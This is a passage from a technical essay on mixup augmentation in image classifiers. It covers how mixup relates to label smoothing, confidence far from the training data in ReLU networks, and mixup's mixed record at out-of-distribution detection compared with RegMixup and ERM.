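The value ε = 1 − θ̄ depends on the first step of the derivation, which assigns each blend to the example with the larger share. Other choices are just as exact. If we skip that step, λ ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 1/2, and the same algebra gives ε = 0.5 for every α, even when α is nearly 0 and mixup is almost the same as ERM. In that case, the noise has to cancel all the smoothing. Huszár's identity gives ε = 0. For α = 1, the same loss therefore contains label smoothing of 0, 0.25 or 0.5, depending on how we divide it.

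The middle value, which comes from assigning each blend to the original it most resembles, is preferable for convenience: the noise stays small, so a quadratic approximation is more likely to work, and ε goes to zero with α, as it should. That doesn't make label smoothing a separate cause within mixup.

The noise and the shrunken inputs can also counteract the smoothed labels. The cat and lorry example, with a linear logit gap wx and α = 1, shows by how much.

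| Training | Best w | Confidence at the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, original inputs | infinite | 1 |
| Smoothed labels (ε = 0.25), original inputs | 1.95 | 0.875 |
| Smoothed labels, shrunken inputs | 2.59 | 0.93 |
| Mixup (with the noise) | 3.54 | 0.97 |

Smoothing the labels alone lowers the confidence at the lorry to 0.875. Shrinking the inputs raises it to 0.93, because the model must reach the same probability closer to the boundary. The noise raises it further, because it moves the label in the same direction as the input, so a steeper slope fits better. At this training example, mixup with α = 1 softens the model only about as much as label smoothing with ε = 0.06. A classifier that can represent any function would not be softened there, since its best prediction is 1.

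In linear regression with squared error, the cancellation is complete. Carratino and colleagues prove that, with an intercept, mixup has exactly the same solution as ordinary least squares. Smoothing the labels alone would multiply the fitted slope by θ̄, but mixup shrinks the inputs by the same factor, and the noise keeps each blend's label consistent with its input.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, tested the parts of the decomposition on deep networks. They used four image datasets and trained four reduced versions of mixup:

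- shrunken inputs and labels without any noise;
- original inputs with mixed labels;
- blends of two images from the same class, with that class as the hard label;
- blends of any two images, with the hard label of the first.

The first two versions made the networks less confident during training, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the softened labels. The two versions with hard labels did not have this effect, were always less accurate than full mixup, and did not consistently beat ERM.

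This is the best evidence for the label smoothing account, because it comes from real networks and separates the effect of the labels from that of the inputs. The second version is label smoothing in expectation if the weight comes from the upper half of the Beta distribution, as in the decomposition. The input stays fixed, so only the average label affects the expected loss. However, the last version does not show that hard labels prevent softening, because it draws the weight differently from Huszár's scheme.

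Some benefits of mixup don't involve soft labels. In *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied ridge regression with more parameters than examples. They proved that adding one mixed example to a large enough training set lowers the error in the estimated weights. Averaging makes the mixed example smaller than a typical real one, which strengthens the ridge penalty relative to the data. On handwritten digits, mixing only images of the same digit, which leaves every label hard, made their model more stable. These results don't show whether the same mechanism affects confidence.

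Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*, extend the hard-label identity to any scheme that moves an input part of the way towards a random partner and keeps its label. If q(λ) is the density with which the original keeps a share λ, the average label at a blend gives the first example a probability of

q(λ) / (q(λ) + q(1 − λ))

If q is the Beta(α + 1, α) density, the formula gives λ, as in mixup. If inputs never move more than halfway, the average label is hard. So the label's softness depends on how often an input moves past the halfway point and keeps its old label.

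Other choices of q give schemes that differ from mixup, and Archambault and colleagues call these untied mixup. With an 18-layer ResNet, the best one they found had an error of 21.86% on CIFAR-100, compared with 21.94% for the best ordinary mixup, and the two were practically equal on CIFAR-10. The average label at each blend is the same in every exact rewriting of the mixup loss, whatever value of ε the rewriting assigns to label smoothing. This average label is soft on the lines between examples of different classes, so mixup's effect on confidence should be easiest to see there.

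## Confidence between the training points and beyond them

Two training examples and a model with a single parameter are enough to compare what ERM, label smoothing and mixup do to confidence near the data and far from it. Put the cat, now class 0, at x = 0 and the lorry, class 1, at x = 1, and fix the boundary halfway between them. The predicted probability of "lorry" is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w(x − 0.5)))

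and training only has to choose the slope w. The examples are half as far apart as they were at −1 and 1, so each slope is twice its earlier value.

### Three slopes for two examples

As before, the best slope is infinite with ERM and finite with label smoothing. With ε = 0.25, the logit gap at the lorry, w/2, should equal log(0.875/0.125), or 1.95, so the best slope is 3.89.

Mixup with α = 1 draws the cat twice in a quarter of all pairs, the lorry twice in another quarter, and one of each in the remaining half. A blend of the two is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, and a blend at x has the label x for "lorry". Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to w to zero gives

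½ ∫₀¹ (p(x) − x)(x − ½) dx = ¼ (1 − p(1))

The left side of the equation comes from the blends, whose soft labels limit the slope. The right side comes from the self-pairs, in which an example mixes with itself and keeps its hard label, so a steeper slope always lowers their loss. The numerical solution is w = 7.08, compared with 5.2 without the self-pairs.

| Training | Slope w | Confidence at x = 0.75 | Confidence at x = 1 | Confidence at x = 2 |
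|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | infinite | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.25 | 3.89 | 0.73 | 0.875 | 0.997 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 7.08 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.99998 |

Mixup and label smoothing both lower the classifier's confidence between the examples, but it returns to near certainty one unit beyond the lorry. Confidence passes 0.99 at x = 1.15 with mixup and at x = 1.68 with label smoothing. At x = 0.75, mixup's target is 0.75 but the model's confidence is 0.85, because a logit that is linear in x can't match the targets everywhere.

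Heavier mixing doesn't necessarily lower the slope. In the limit of infinite α, every blend of the cat and the lorry is at the midpoint, where the model gives 0.5 whatever its slope. Only the self-pairs then influence w, so the best slope is infinite again. Self-pairs are rare in a large training set, but pairs from the same class also have hard labels and should have a similar effect.

### What the mixup loss leaves free

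The near certainty at x = 2 comes from the shape of the logistic model. Mixup never creates a training input beyond x = 1, so its loss is the same for any two classifiers that agree between 0 and 1. One could extend the logit gap in a straight line, as in the table. Another could keep the gap constant from x = 1 onwards, which would hold its confidence at 0.97. In a third, the gap could shrink to zero at x = 2, where the confidence would be 0.5.

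Training on these targets doesn't encourage caution past the edge of the data either. The logit gap that matches them exactly is log(x/(1 − x)). Its slope, 1/(x(1 − x)), rises from 4 at the midpoint to about 21 at x = 0.95 and grows without limit as x approaches the lorry at x = 1. A network that followed the targets closely would still be growing more confident when it reached the edge of the data.

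Mixup trains on the straight lines between all pairs of training examples. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 have about 1.25 billion such lines, but lines have no volume, so they leave almost all of the images' convex hull uncovered. If images of a cat, a dog and a lorry form the corners of a triangle, mixup trains on its three edges but not at its centre, where one might expect a probability of 1/3 for each class. The loss affects predictions at such points only because a network's output changes gradually between nearby inputs.

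Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with mixup and one without, on blends of two random training images. They counted a miss whenever the predicted class matched neither image's class. The mixup network had fewer misses, and its output was less sensitive to small changes in the input. They argue that linear behaviour between training examples also reduces unwanted oscillations outside them, but they didn't test this, because they only took measurements between training images.

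El-Laham and colleagues propose a variant, ProbMix, whose classification loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training inputs. It leaves the inputs unmixed, averages the logits that the network gives the two originals, and uses the mixed label as the target. In the two-point example with a straight-line logit, this average equals the model's logit at the blend, so ProbMix and mixup have the same best slope. With a flexible network, the two methods would differ. Mixup would allow a confidence of 1 at the lorry, while ProbMix, with the same pairs, would hold it at 0.97 there and leave the points in between unconstrained.

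### What mixup does to the last-layer features

Mixup also changes a network's features, the numbers that the last layer compares with a template for each class. Late in ordinary training, each class's features collapse towards a single point that lines up with the class's template, and the points for different classes are equally far apart. Researchers call this neural collapse. In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) studied how mixup changes this pattern. They trained a wide ResNet and a vision transformer with mixup (α = 1) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of clothing images. They then picked three classes at random and projected the features of mixed training images onto a plane, where the three templates form a triangle.

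Blends of two images from the same class landed at the corners of the triangle, whatever the mixing weight. Blends of different classes formed narrow channels along the decision boundaries, with the most even blends near the middle of each channel. The channels became sparse as λ approached 0 or 1. When Fisher and colleagues fed blends to networks trained without mixup, the features were loosely aligned with the templates, and the area between the corners was noisy. In networks trained with mixup and squared error instead of cross-entropy, the features of a blend were plain averages of the class features.

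Fisher and colleagues also derived the ideal features in a simplified model that treats the features of each blend as free variables, adds a small penalty on their size, and assumes that the templates are equally spaced. In this model, the best features for a same-class blend don't depend on λ, while those for a different-class blend combine the two templates in proportions that depend on λ. For ten classes and the weak penalty from their illustration, the formula puts the correct logit for a same-class blend 15.7 above each of the others. For an image that is 90% cat and 10% lorry, the cat logit is only 2.2 above the lorry logit, and at 99% cat it is 4.6 above. Even a small share of a second class therefore moves the ideal features a long way towards the boundary, which fits the sparse ends of the channels.

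The real channels were longer than the ideal ones. When Fisher and colleagues stretched the ideal features to resemble the real ones, the loss rose only marginally, so mixup does not constrain the geometry very tightly. Holding the templates in equally spaced positions during training brought the real features closer to the theory, and accuracy was 97.35%.

This geometry lowers confidence because the two leading logits are nearly equal in the middle of a channel. An even blend gets a probability of about 0.5 for each class, and predictive entropy is highest there. Small variations in the features can also push such a blend across the boundary, so accuracy falls along with confidence. Fisher and colleagues attribute mixup's better calibration to this joint decline. Their argument covers mixed training images, and they only expect it to apply to test images because some test features will resemble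 those of blends.

Their own calibration results show that the geometry is only part of the explanation. With α = 1 on CIFAR-10, both architectures developed channels, but the expected calibration error fell from 0.122 to 0.014 for the vision transformer and rose from 0.024 to 0.077 for the wide ResNet. With α = 0.4, the wide ResNet's error was 0.013. As with label smoothing, lowering confidence improves calibration only if the network was overconfident to begin with.

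### Test images and the convex hull

Balestriero and colleagues claim that new images almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training set, based partly on a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely lies outside the hull of N earlier points if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and inside it if N is above. For 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

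Photographs don't fill a ball, and one might hope that they vary in only a few ways and so stay inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues tested this idea with artificial data on a curve, which has one intrinsic dimension but winds through many. The number of points needed to enclose a new one still grew exponentially. What matters is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. They then measured the share of test images that fall inside the hull after reducing each image to a few numbers:

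| Representation of CIFAR images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection of the pixels | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| Features of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet | 92% | 21% | 0% |

The features of a trained network are no better than a random projection at keeping new points inside the convex hull of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives a geometric reason, which is that most of the volume lies near the boundary when data have many intrinsic dimensions. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, 63% of the volume lies in the outer 1% of the radius. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that when an input has more dimensions than there are training examples, a new point almost never lies in the hull. STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, is such a case, with 27,648 numbers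 per full-size image and only 5,000 labelled training images.

Mixup influences predictions for test images outside the hull only indirectly, through the network behaving similarly at nearby inputs. Every method relies on this, including ERM, whose loss covers only the training images themselves. Test images lie fairly close to the hull, which *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* explains by groups of training images that form a surface near each test image. A short step outside the hull also changes little in the two-point example, where mixup's confidence is 0.97 at the lorry and 0.98 at x = 1.05. As the distance grows, predictions gradually come to depend more on the shape of the model.

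### Why ReLU networks become certain far away

Most convolutional networks in the mixup experiments use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost any input x, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as x is multiplied by an ever larger number t.

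The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides. Inside each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so the ray from the origin through x can't leave a region and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them.

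In that last region, the logit of class k at the point tx is t(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed for the region. As t grows, the class with the largest v_k·x eventually has the highest logit. Its lead over every other class then grows linearly with t, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

The theorem has these conditions:

- The layers must be piecewise linear, which includes convolutions, skip connections, and max and average pooling.
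- No region may have two classes with identical v_k. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak, since an ordinarily trained network would hardly violate it.
- "Almost any" input excludes directions in which two classes tie for the largest v_k·x, which have probability zero.
- Inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values can't, so the theorem does not apply directly to valid images.

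The proof doesn't depend on how the network learned its weights, so the theorem covers ReLU networks trained with mixup or label smoothing as well as those trained with ERM. Training can change how fast the largest logit's lead over the others grows, and so how far out confidence gets close to 1, but it can't prevent confidence from reaching 1 in the limit. Temperature scaling can't either, because dividing the logits by T only makes the lead grow T times more slowly.

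Hein and colleagues measured the factor, of at least 1, by which an image of random noise must be multiplied for a network's confidence to reach 99.9%. To see whether this matters for valid images, they also clipped the scaled images back to the allowed pixel range and counted those with a confidence above 95%. They compared ordinary training with their own method, ACET, which adds noise images to the training set, searches near each one for the version that makes the network most confident, and trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly across the classes on that version.

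| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Overconfident after clipping, ordinary | Overconfident after clipping, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Even ACET, which was designed for this problem, only moved the point of certainty further out, and for CIFAR-100 it did not move it at all. The limits on pixel values are not a good reason to dismiss the theorem, because almost all of the clipped images fooled the ordinary networks. Hein and colleagues did not include mixup, which gives a network no training inputs outside the hull and so has less direct influence there than ACET does.

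### Pushing photographs out of the hull

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested mixup outside the hull directly, in an appendix to their paper. They took a VGG-16 trained on STL-10 and moved images in random directions:

X′ = X + μ d̂

Each entry of the random vector d lies between −1 and 1, and μ sets the size of the push. There are so few training images relative to the number of dimensions that any push in a random direction leads out of their convex hull. The experiment compared a network trained with mixup, a baseline trained with ERM, and the same baseline with temperature scaling.

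The baseline lost confidence and then quickly regained it as the images moved further away. The mixup network's confidence fell gradually, at about the same pace as its accuracy. At the largest push, μ = 100, the mixup network was still right about 25% of the time, compared with 10% for the baseline, which is chance level for ten classes. The temperature-scaled baseline was as accurate as the unscaled baseline but lost confidence quickly. Thulasidasan and colleagues noted its low confidence at a push of only 0.01 and concluded that temperature-scaled models are less robust to noise. If d̂ has unit length, as the notation suggests, that push changes each pixel value by less than 0.0001, so the low confidence probably came from the scaling itself.

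On the same reading, a push of 100 changes each value by about 0.6. That is a lot of noise, but it is comparable to the ordinary variation in images whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 1. The experiment therefore covers a limited range, whereas the theorem concerns what happens as μ grows without bound.

### Why both results can be right

A simple linear model would produce the baseline's dip and recovery in confidence. Suppose the logit gap between the right class and its closest rival starts at 6 and falls by 0.2 for each unit of μ. Confidence drops to 0.5 at μ = 30, where the two classes tie. Beyond that the rival has the higher logit, and confidence in the wrong answer reaches 0.99 at μ = 53. If the gap instead falls by 0.05 per unit, it is still 1 at μ = 100, and confidence has declined smoothly to 0.73. The same dip then occurs at μ = 120, outside the range of the experiment.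 Mixup's lower sensitivity to the input would slow the fall in this way if it persists outside the hull, though Zhang, Cisse and colleagues measured it only inside.

The accuracy figures support this explanation. Hein and colleagues' argument also works for a ray that starts at an image X and runs in the direction d. Once μ is large enough, the direction alone determines which ReLUs are active, apart from exceptional directions. The network then predicts the class with the largest v_k·d whatever the original image showed, so its accuracy must be at chance level. At μ = 100, the baseline's accuracy had fallen to chance, 10%, but the mixup network's was still 25%. The mixup network's predictions therefore still depended on the original images, so it had not yet reached the range in which the theorem implies certainty. For a large enough μ, its confidence should rise again too, and its accuracy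 should fall to 10%.

A finding by Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) may explain why confidence falls before it rises. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, they found that predictions tend to drift towards one constant answer as inputs become less familiar. That answer is close to the best one a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, the best such answer is to give each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training set. They observed the drift on eight datasets of images and text, with convolutional networks and transformers, but there were exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

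Kang and colleagues traced the drift to shrinking features. The weights of the later layers respond mainly to a few directions that matter for the training data. An unfamiliar image has less of its signal in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the network's constant terms increasingly determine the output. This explains a fall in confidence over moderate distances but does not contradict the theorem, because the signal outweighs the constant terms once the input is multiplied by a large enough number.

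Mixup does not change the best constant prediction, which the network's predictions drift towards far from the training data. The average mixed label equals the average original label, so this prediction still gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1. If mixup makes a network less confident at moderate distances, it must do so by changing how quickly the signal shrinks or how steeply the logits respond to what is left. Thulasidasan and colleagues' experiment can't separate these two effects, and it covers one architecture, one dataset and one way of moving inputs away from the training data.

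### Changing the architecture

Networks that don't extrapolate linearly can avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues give the example of a radial basis function network, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points. The bumps shrink towards zero far from all of these points, so the class probabilities become nearly equal. If there are ten classes, the bump width parameter γ is 1, and the total difference between the bump weights of any two classes is at most 10, their formula gives probabilities within 0.01 of 0.1 for every input at least about 2.2 from the nearest training point.

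Layer normalisation rescales the activations for each input to a standard size. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) point out that this keeps the logits bounded, so confidence can't approach 1 as inputs move further from the training data. Batch normalisation, which Thulasidasan and colleagues used, doesn't bound the logits, because it uses fixed statistics from the training data at test time.

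Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a related result for infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the average prediction grow without limit far from the data, but one such layer anywhere in the network keeps it bounded for every training set. In experiments on one-dimensional curves, the predictions of small ReLU networks extended the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while those of networks with layer normalisation quickly levelled off.

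A bound on the logits doesn't guarantee low confidence. With two classes, a logit gap that levels off at 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995. For a network with layer normalisation, confidence far from the training data depends on where the gap levels off, and mixup could affect that level through the values the network learns near the data. None of these studies tested mixup in such networks outside the hull.

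Rashid and colleagues propose a remedy that also works for ReLU networks. They add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, whose logit is a positively weighted sum of the squared features. The ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to the features, so the extra one eventually overtakes them. For example, a logit of 0.01t² passes one of 5t at t = 500. They train the extra class on images from other sources and prove that, far from the data, it has the highest probability in almost every direction. Training on such images is not enough without the squared term. In their two-dimensional illustration, a network trained to give uncertain predictions on outliers had low confidence near the data but became confident again further out. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) gives a similar guarantee for a modified ReLU classifier, with a formula for the distance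 at which its predictions become close to uniform.

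## Telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones

The extra class that Rashid and colleagues propose needs a modified network and a supply of outlier images. Most researchers instead try to recognise an out-of-distribution (OOD) input from the outputs of an ordinary network. None of the network's classes fits such an input, so the network should decline to answer. The simplest detector applies a threshold to the confidence or the predictive entropy, and declines when the confidence is too low or the entropy too high.

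### Why lower confidence is not enough

A stricter threshold rejects more OOD inputs but also more ordinary ones. AUROC summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. For a detector based on confidence, it is the probability that a random OOD input gets a lower confidence than a random ordinary one. Some researchers also report FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the ordinary ones.

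Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose a network gives three ordinary images confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and two OOD images 0.90 and 0.60. If each ordinary image is paired with each OOD image, the OOD image has the lower confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Another training method might give the ordinary images 0.80, 0.75 and 0.65, and the OOD images 0.78 and 0.55. Every confidence has fallen, but detection is worse, because the OOD image now has the lower confidence in only four pairs and the AUROC is 67%.

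Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) point out in *TrustMix* that even a detector that ranks inputs well from familiar to unfamiliar doesn't determine what to predict for the unfamiliar ones. Their method, which is unrelated to mixup despite its name, blends a trained network's output with a fixed fallback prediction and gives the fallback more weight as inputs move away from the training data.

### Two experiments that disagree

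Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on STL-10 with α = 0.4, then tested it on photographs from ImageNet classes absent from its training data and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training images. They also tested temperature scaling and Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps dropout on at test time and averages several predictions.

| Method | AUROC, unseen ImageNet classes (%) | AUROC, Gaussian noise (%) |
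|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.6 | 73.3 |
| Mixup | 83.3 | 95.9 |
| ERM with temperature scaling | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 78.9 | 70.6 |

Mixup gained 22.7 points on noise, but only 2.7 points on unseen classes, which could lie within the variation between training runs.

Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute the low AUROC of temperature scaling to lower confidence on both kinds of input, but that alone would leave the AUROC unchanged. Scaling can also change the order of the inputs when there are more than two classes. With ten classes, an input whose top logit is 3 and whose other logits are all 0 has a confidence of 0.69, while an input with logits of 3 and 2.3 and eight logits of −10 has 0.67. At a temperature of 3, their order reverses, as the first falls to 0.23 and the second only to 0.53. Even so, a drop almost to chance is surprising, because at very high temperatures the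 order depends on how far the top logit exceeds the average logit, which should still give some indication of the network's certainty.

In *RegMixup*, Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that mixup makes detection worse, which they note contradicts the earlier paper. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over five runs. The OOD images came from the other CIFAR dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet. The last column of the table gives results for RegMixup, their modified version of mixup.

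| Network and training set | OOD images | ERM | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.6 | 83.2 | 89.6 |
| | SVHN | 96.0 | 87.5 | 96.7 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 86.4 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 81.3 |
| | SVHN | 79.7 | 78.7 | 89.3 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 81.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.6 | 84.2 | 89.6 |
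| | SVHN | 93.2 | 89.4 | 95.4 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 87.8 | 84.9 | 90.0 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| | SVHN | 82.5 | 76.9 | 88.7 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 79.9 | 80.1 | 82.6 |

Mixup had a lower AUROC than ERM in eleven of the twelve tests, by as much as 8.5 points.

The mixing strength can't explain the disagreement, because Pinto and colleagues used α = 0.3, close to the 0.4 of Thulasidasan and colleagues. The detection score probably isn't the cause either. Thulasidasan and colleagues used confidence as the score. Pinto and colleagues used entropy for mixup, and for ERM and RegMixup they used the Dempster–Shafer score, K/(K + Σ_k exp(z_k)), which is high when all the logits are low. They chose the score that worked best for each method, so mixup was not at a disadvantage. They report that the maximum probability was often only slightly worse than the other scores.

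The remaining differences are the data and the network. STL-10 has 5,000 labelled training images, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. A network trained with hard labels may memorise such a small set more thoroughly, which would leave mixup more to correct. VGG-16 lacks the skip connections of the other two networks. Since the dataset and the network changed together, the two papers can't show which change matters. The negative result is less likely to be a peculiarity of one set-up, because it holds for two networks and two training sets.

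Mixup's large gain on noise does not carry over to other set-ups either. *CutMix* (2019) tested a PyramidNet-200 trained on CIFAR-100 against five sets of photographs and two kinds of noise, uniform and Gaussian. Mixup raised accuracy but made detection much worse, especially on noise. The researchers had an interest in mixup's weaknesses because they were introducing a rival method, also called CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area. However, their result agrees with that of Pinto and colleagues.

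Results are closer on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence. For a ResNet-50, Pinto and colleagues measured an AUROC of 56.0% with ERM and 55.5% with mixup, both barely above chance. *Observations on K-image Expansion of Image-Mixing Augmentation for Classification* (2021) measured the area under the precision–recall curve on the same dataset. A ResNet-50 trained without augmentation scored best, ahead of those trained with mixup (16.3%) and CutMix (15.9%).

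### High entropy at every mixing weight

Pinto and colleagues attribute mixup's poor detection of unfamiliar inputs to high entropy on almost every input, familiar or not. The mixing weight λ is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so the network almost never trains on a clean image with a hard label. It learns to give softened predictions everywhere, so its entropy is a poor guide to whether an input is familiar.

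One experiment used a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 random pairs of images from different classes. Each pair was blended at 20 evenly spaced values of the mixing weight λ, and the entropy of the 20,000 predictions was plotted against λ. With ERM, the entropy was low at every λ. With mixup, it was higher at almost every λ, including values near 0 and 1, where the blend is nearly an ordinary photograph.

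A network that matched mixup's targets exactly would produce a different map, with entropy of 0 at both ends, 0.33 where one image makes up 90% of the blend, and 0.69 in the middle. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that the best prediction under mixup is still a hard one at the training images. Minimising the mixup loss therefore doesn't require high entropy on clean images, so the softness there must come from how a real network approximates the targets.

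A network trained with mixup sees many nearly clean images, even if it never sees an exactly clean one. With α = 0.3, the weaker image contributes less than 1% in about 28% of pairs, and few people could tell such a blend from the original. One in ten random CIFAR-10 pairs also combines two images from the same class, so the blend has a hard label.

A better explanation may be that the nearly clean images have conflicting targets. The best gap between the two leading logits is infinite for a clean image but, as in the model of Fisher and colleagues, drops below 5 once another class contributes 1%. A network whose output changes gradually can't match this steep drop, so it gives all the nearly clean images a moderate gap. Ordinary test images then also get moderate gaps, closer to those of OOD images.

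The temperatures that Pinto and colleagues fitted on held-out data partly support their explanation. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the best temperature was 1.32 with ERM and 0.73 with mixup, so the mixup network was underconfident. On CIFAR-100, the best temperature with mixup was 1.09, which indicates slight overconfidence, but mixup still lowered the AUROC on all three OOD sets, by 0.4 to 2.7 points. Mixup can therefore make unfamiliar images harder to tell from familiar ones without making the network underconfident.

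### RegMixup

RegMixup, the remedy of Pinto and colleagues, keeps the ordinary loss and adds the mixup loss to it. If ℓ(x, y) is the cross-entropy at input x for label y, the loss for one example is

L = ℓ(x_i, y_i) + η ℓ(x̃_i, ỹ_i)

Here x̃_i and ỹ_i are the mixed input and label, and η sets the weight of the mixup term. In terms of vicinal risk minimisation, the training distribution combines ERM's point masses, weighted by 1/(1 + η), with mixup's neighbourhoods. Pinto and colleagues found that the results varied little with η and used η = 1, which weights the two parts equally. Because each step processes both the clean and the mixed images, training takes about 1.5 times as long as with ERM, compared with 1.2 times for mixup.

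They chose α by accuracy on held-out images. For mixup alone, the best values were 0.3 on both CIFAR datasets and 0.1 on ImageNet. For RegMixup, the best values were 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With α = 20, about 80% of the mixing weights lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so most blends are nearly even. Mixup alone does badly with such values because the network is hardly ever trained on anything like a test image. The held-out accuracy of the WideResNet on CIFAR-100 fell from 81.1% at α = 0.3 to 78.4% at α = 20. With RegMixup, it rose from 80.9% at α = 0.1 to 82.5% at α = 10, since the clean images keep the network accurate on ordinary photographs.

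Large values of α also remove the conflict around the clean images. With α = 20, the image with the smaller weight still makes up at least 30% of the mix in about 99 blends out of 100. The network can therefore be confident near each photograph and uncertain some distance away. In the entropy map for RegMixup, entropy is very low near λ = 0 and λ = 1 and high in between. Pinto and colleagues call this an entropy barrier. They suggest that heavy blends stand in for OOD images, and that their nearly even labels teach the network to be uncertain about such inputs.

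The last step is an inference, because the maps show entropy only for blends of training images. A house number doesn't look like an overlay of a cat and a lorry, so low confidence on the overlay doesn't guarantee low confidence on the house number.

RegMixup still beat ERM at detecting unfamiliar inputs in all twelve tests, by 0.1 to 9.6 points. The WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with RegMixup had an AUROC of 89.6% against CIFAR-100, 96.7% against SVHN and 90.2% against Tiny ImageNet, each higher than with ERM or mixup. On CIFAR-100 images, the two networks trained on CIFAR-10 have the same ERM score and the same RegMixup score to two decimals, which may be a copying error.

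Pinto and colleagues also tested deep ensembles, which average the predictions of five separately trained networks. The ensembles had a higher AUROC than RegMixup in eight of the twelve tests but needed five times as much computation. On ImageNet-O, RegMixup reached 57.1% and the ensemble 53.3%, so neither detects those images well.

### Accuracy under covariate shift

Detection concerns inputs that belong to none of the network's classes. Under covariate shift, inputs differ from the training data but still belong to those classes, and mixup helps the network classify them correctly. Pinto and colleagues measured the accuracy of the WideResNet on CIFAR images with 15 types of corruption at five strengths, and on two newer CIFAR-10 test sets with natural shifts. They also measured the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on variants of ImageNet that include sketches and photographs that classifiers find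 hard.

| Test images | ERM (%) | Mixup (%) | RegMixup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 96.1 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 76.6 | 81.7 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 52.5 | 57.0 | 59.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.7 | 26.3 | 27.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

Mixup's largest gains are on the synthetic corruptions, about five points on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. Its gains on the natural shifts are mostly between half a point and two points. Mixup's lower confidence also suited corrupted images in calibration tests by Carratino and colleagues.

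The same mixup network that gained 5.1 points of accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 lost 8.5 points of AUROC at detecting SVHN images as unfamiliar. A network must be insensitive to an image's unusual features to classify a blurred cat, but sensitive to them to reject a house number.

Other training methods show that a network can be better than ERM at classifying corrupted images but worse at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, or the reverse. The CutMix network classified only 71.4% of the corrupted images correctly, fewer than ERM, but its AUROC against Tiny ImageNet was 91.7%, above ERM's 86.4%. AugMix, which trains a network to give consistent answers under random changes to an image, classified 90.0% of the corrupted images correctly, more than ERM, but its AUROC against SVHN was 91.3%, below ERM's 96.0%. A claim that mixup improves "robustness" may therefore be true for accuracy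 under covariate shift and false for OOD detection.

### Tests with other detectors

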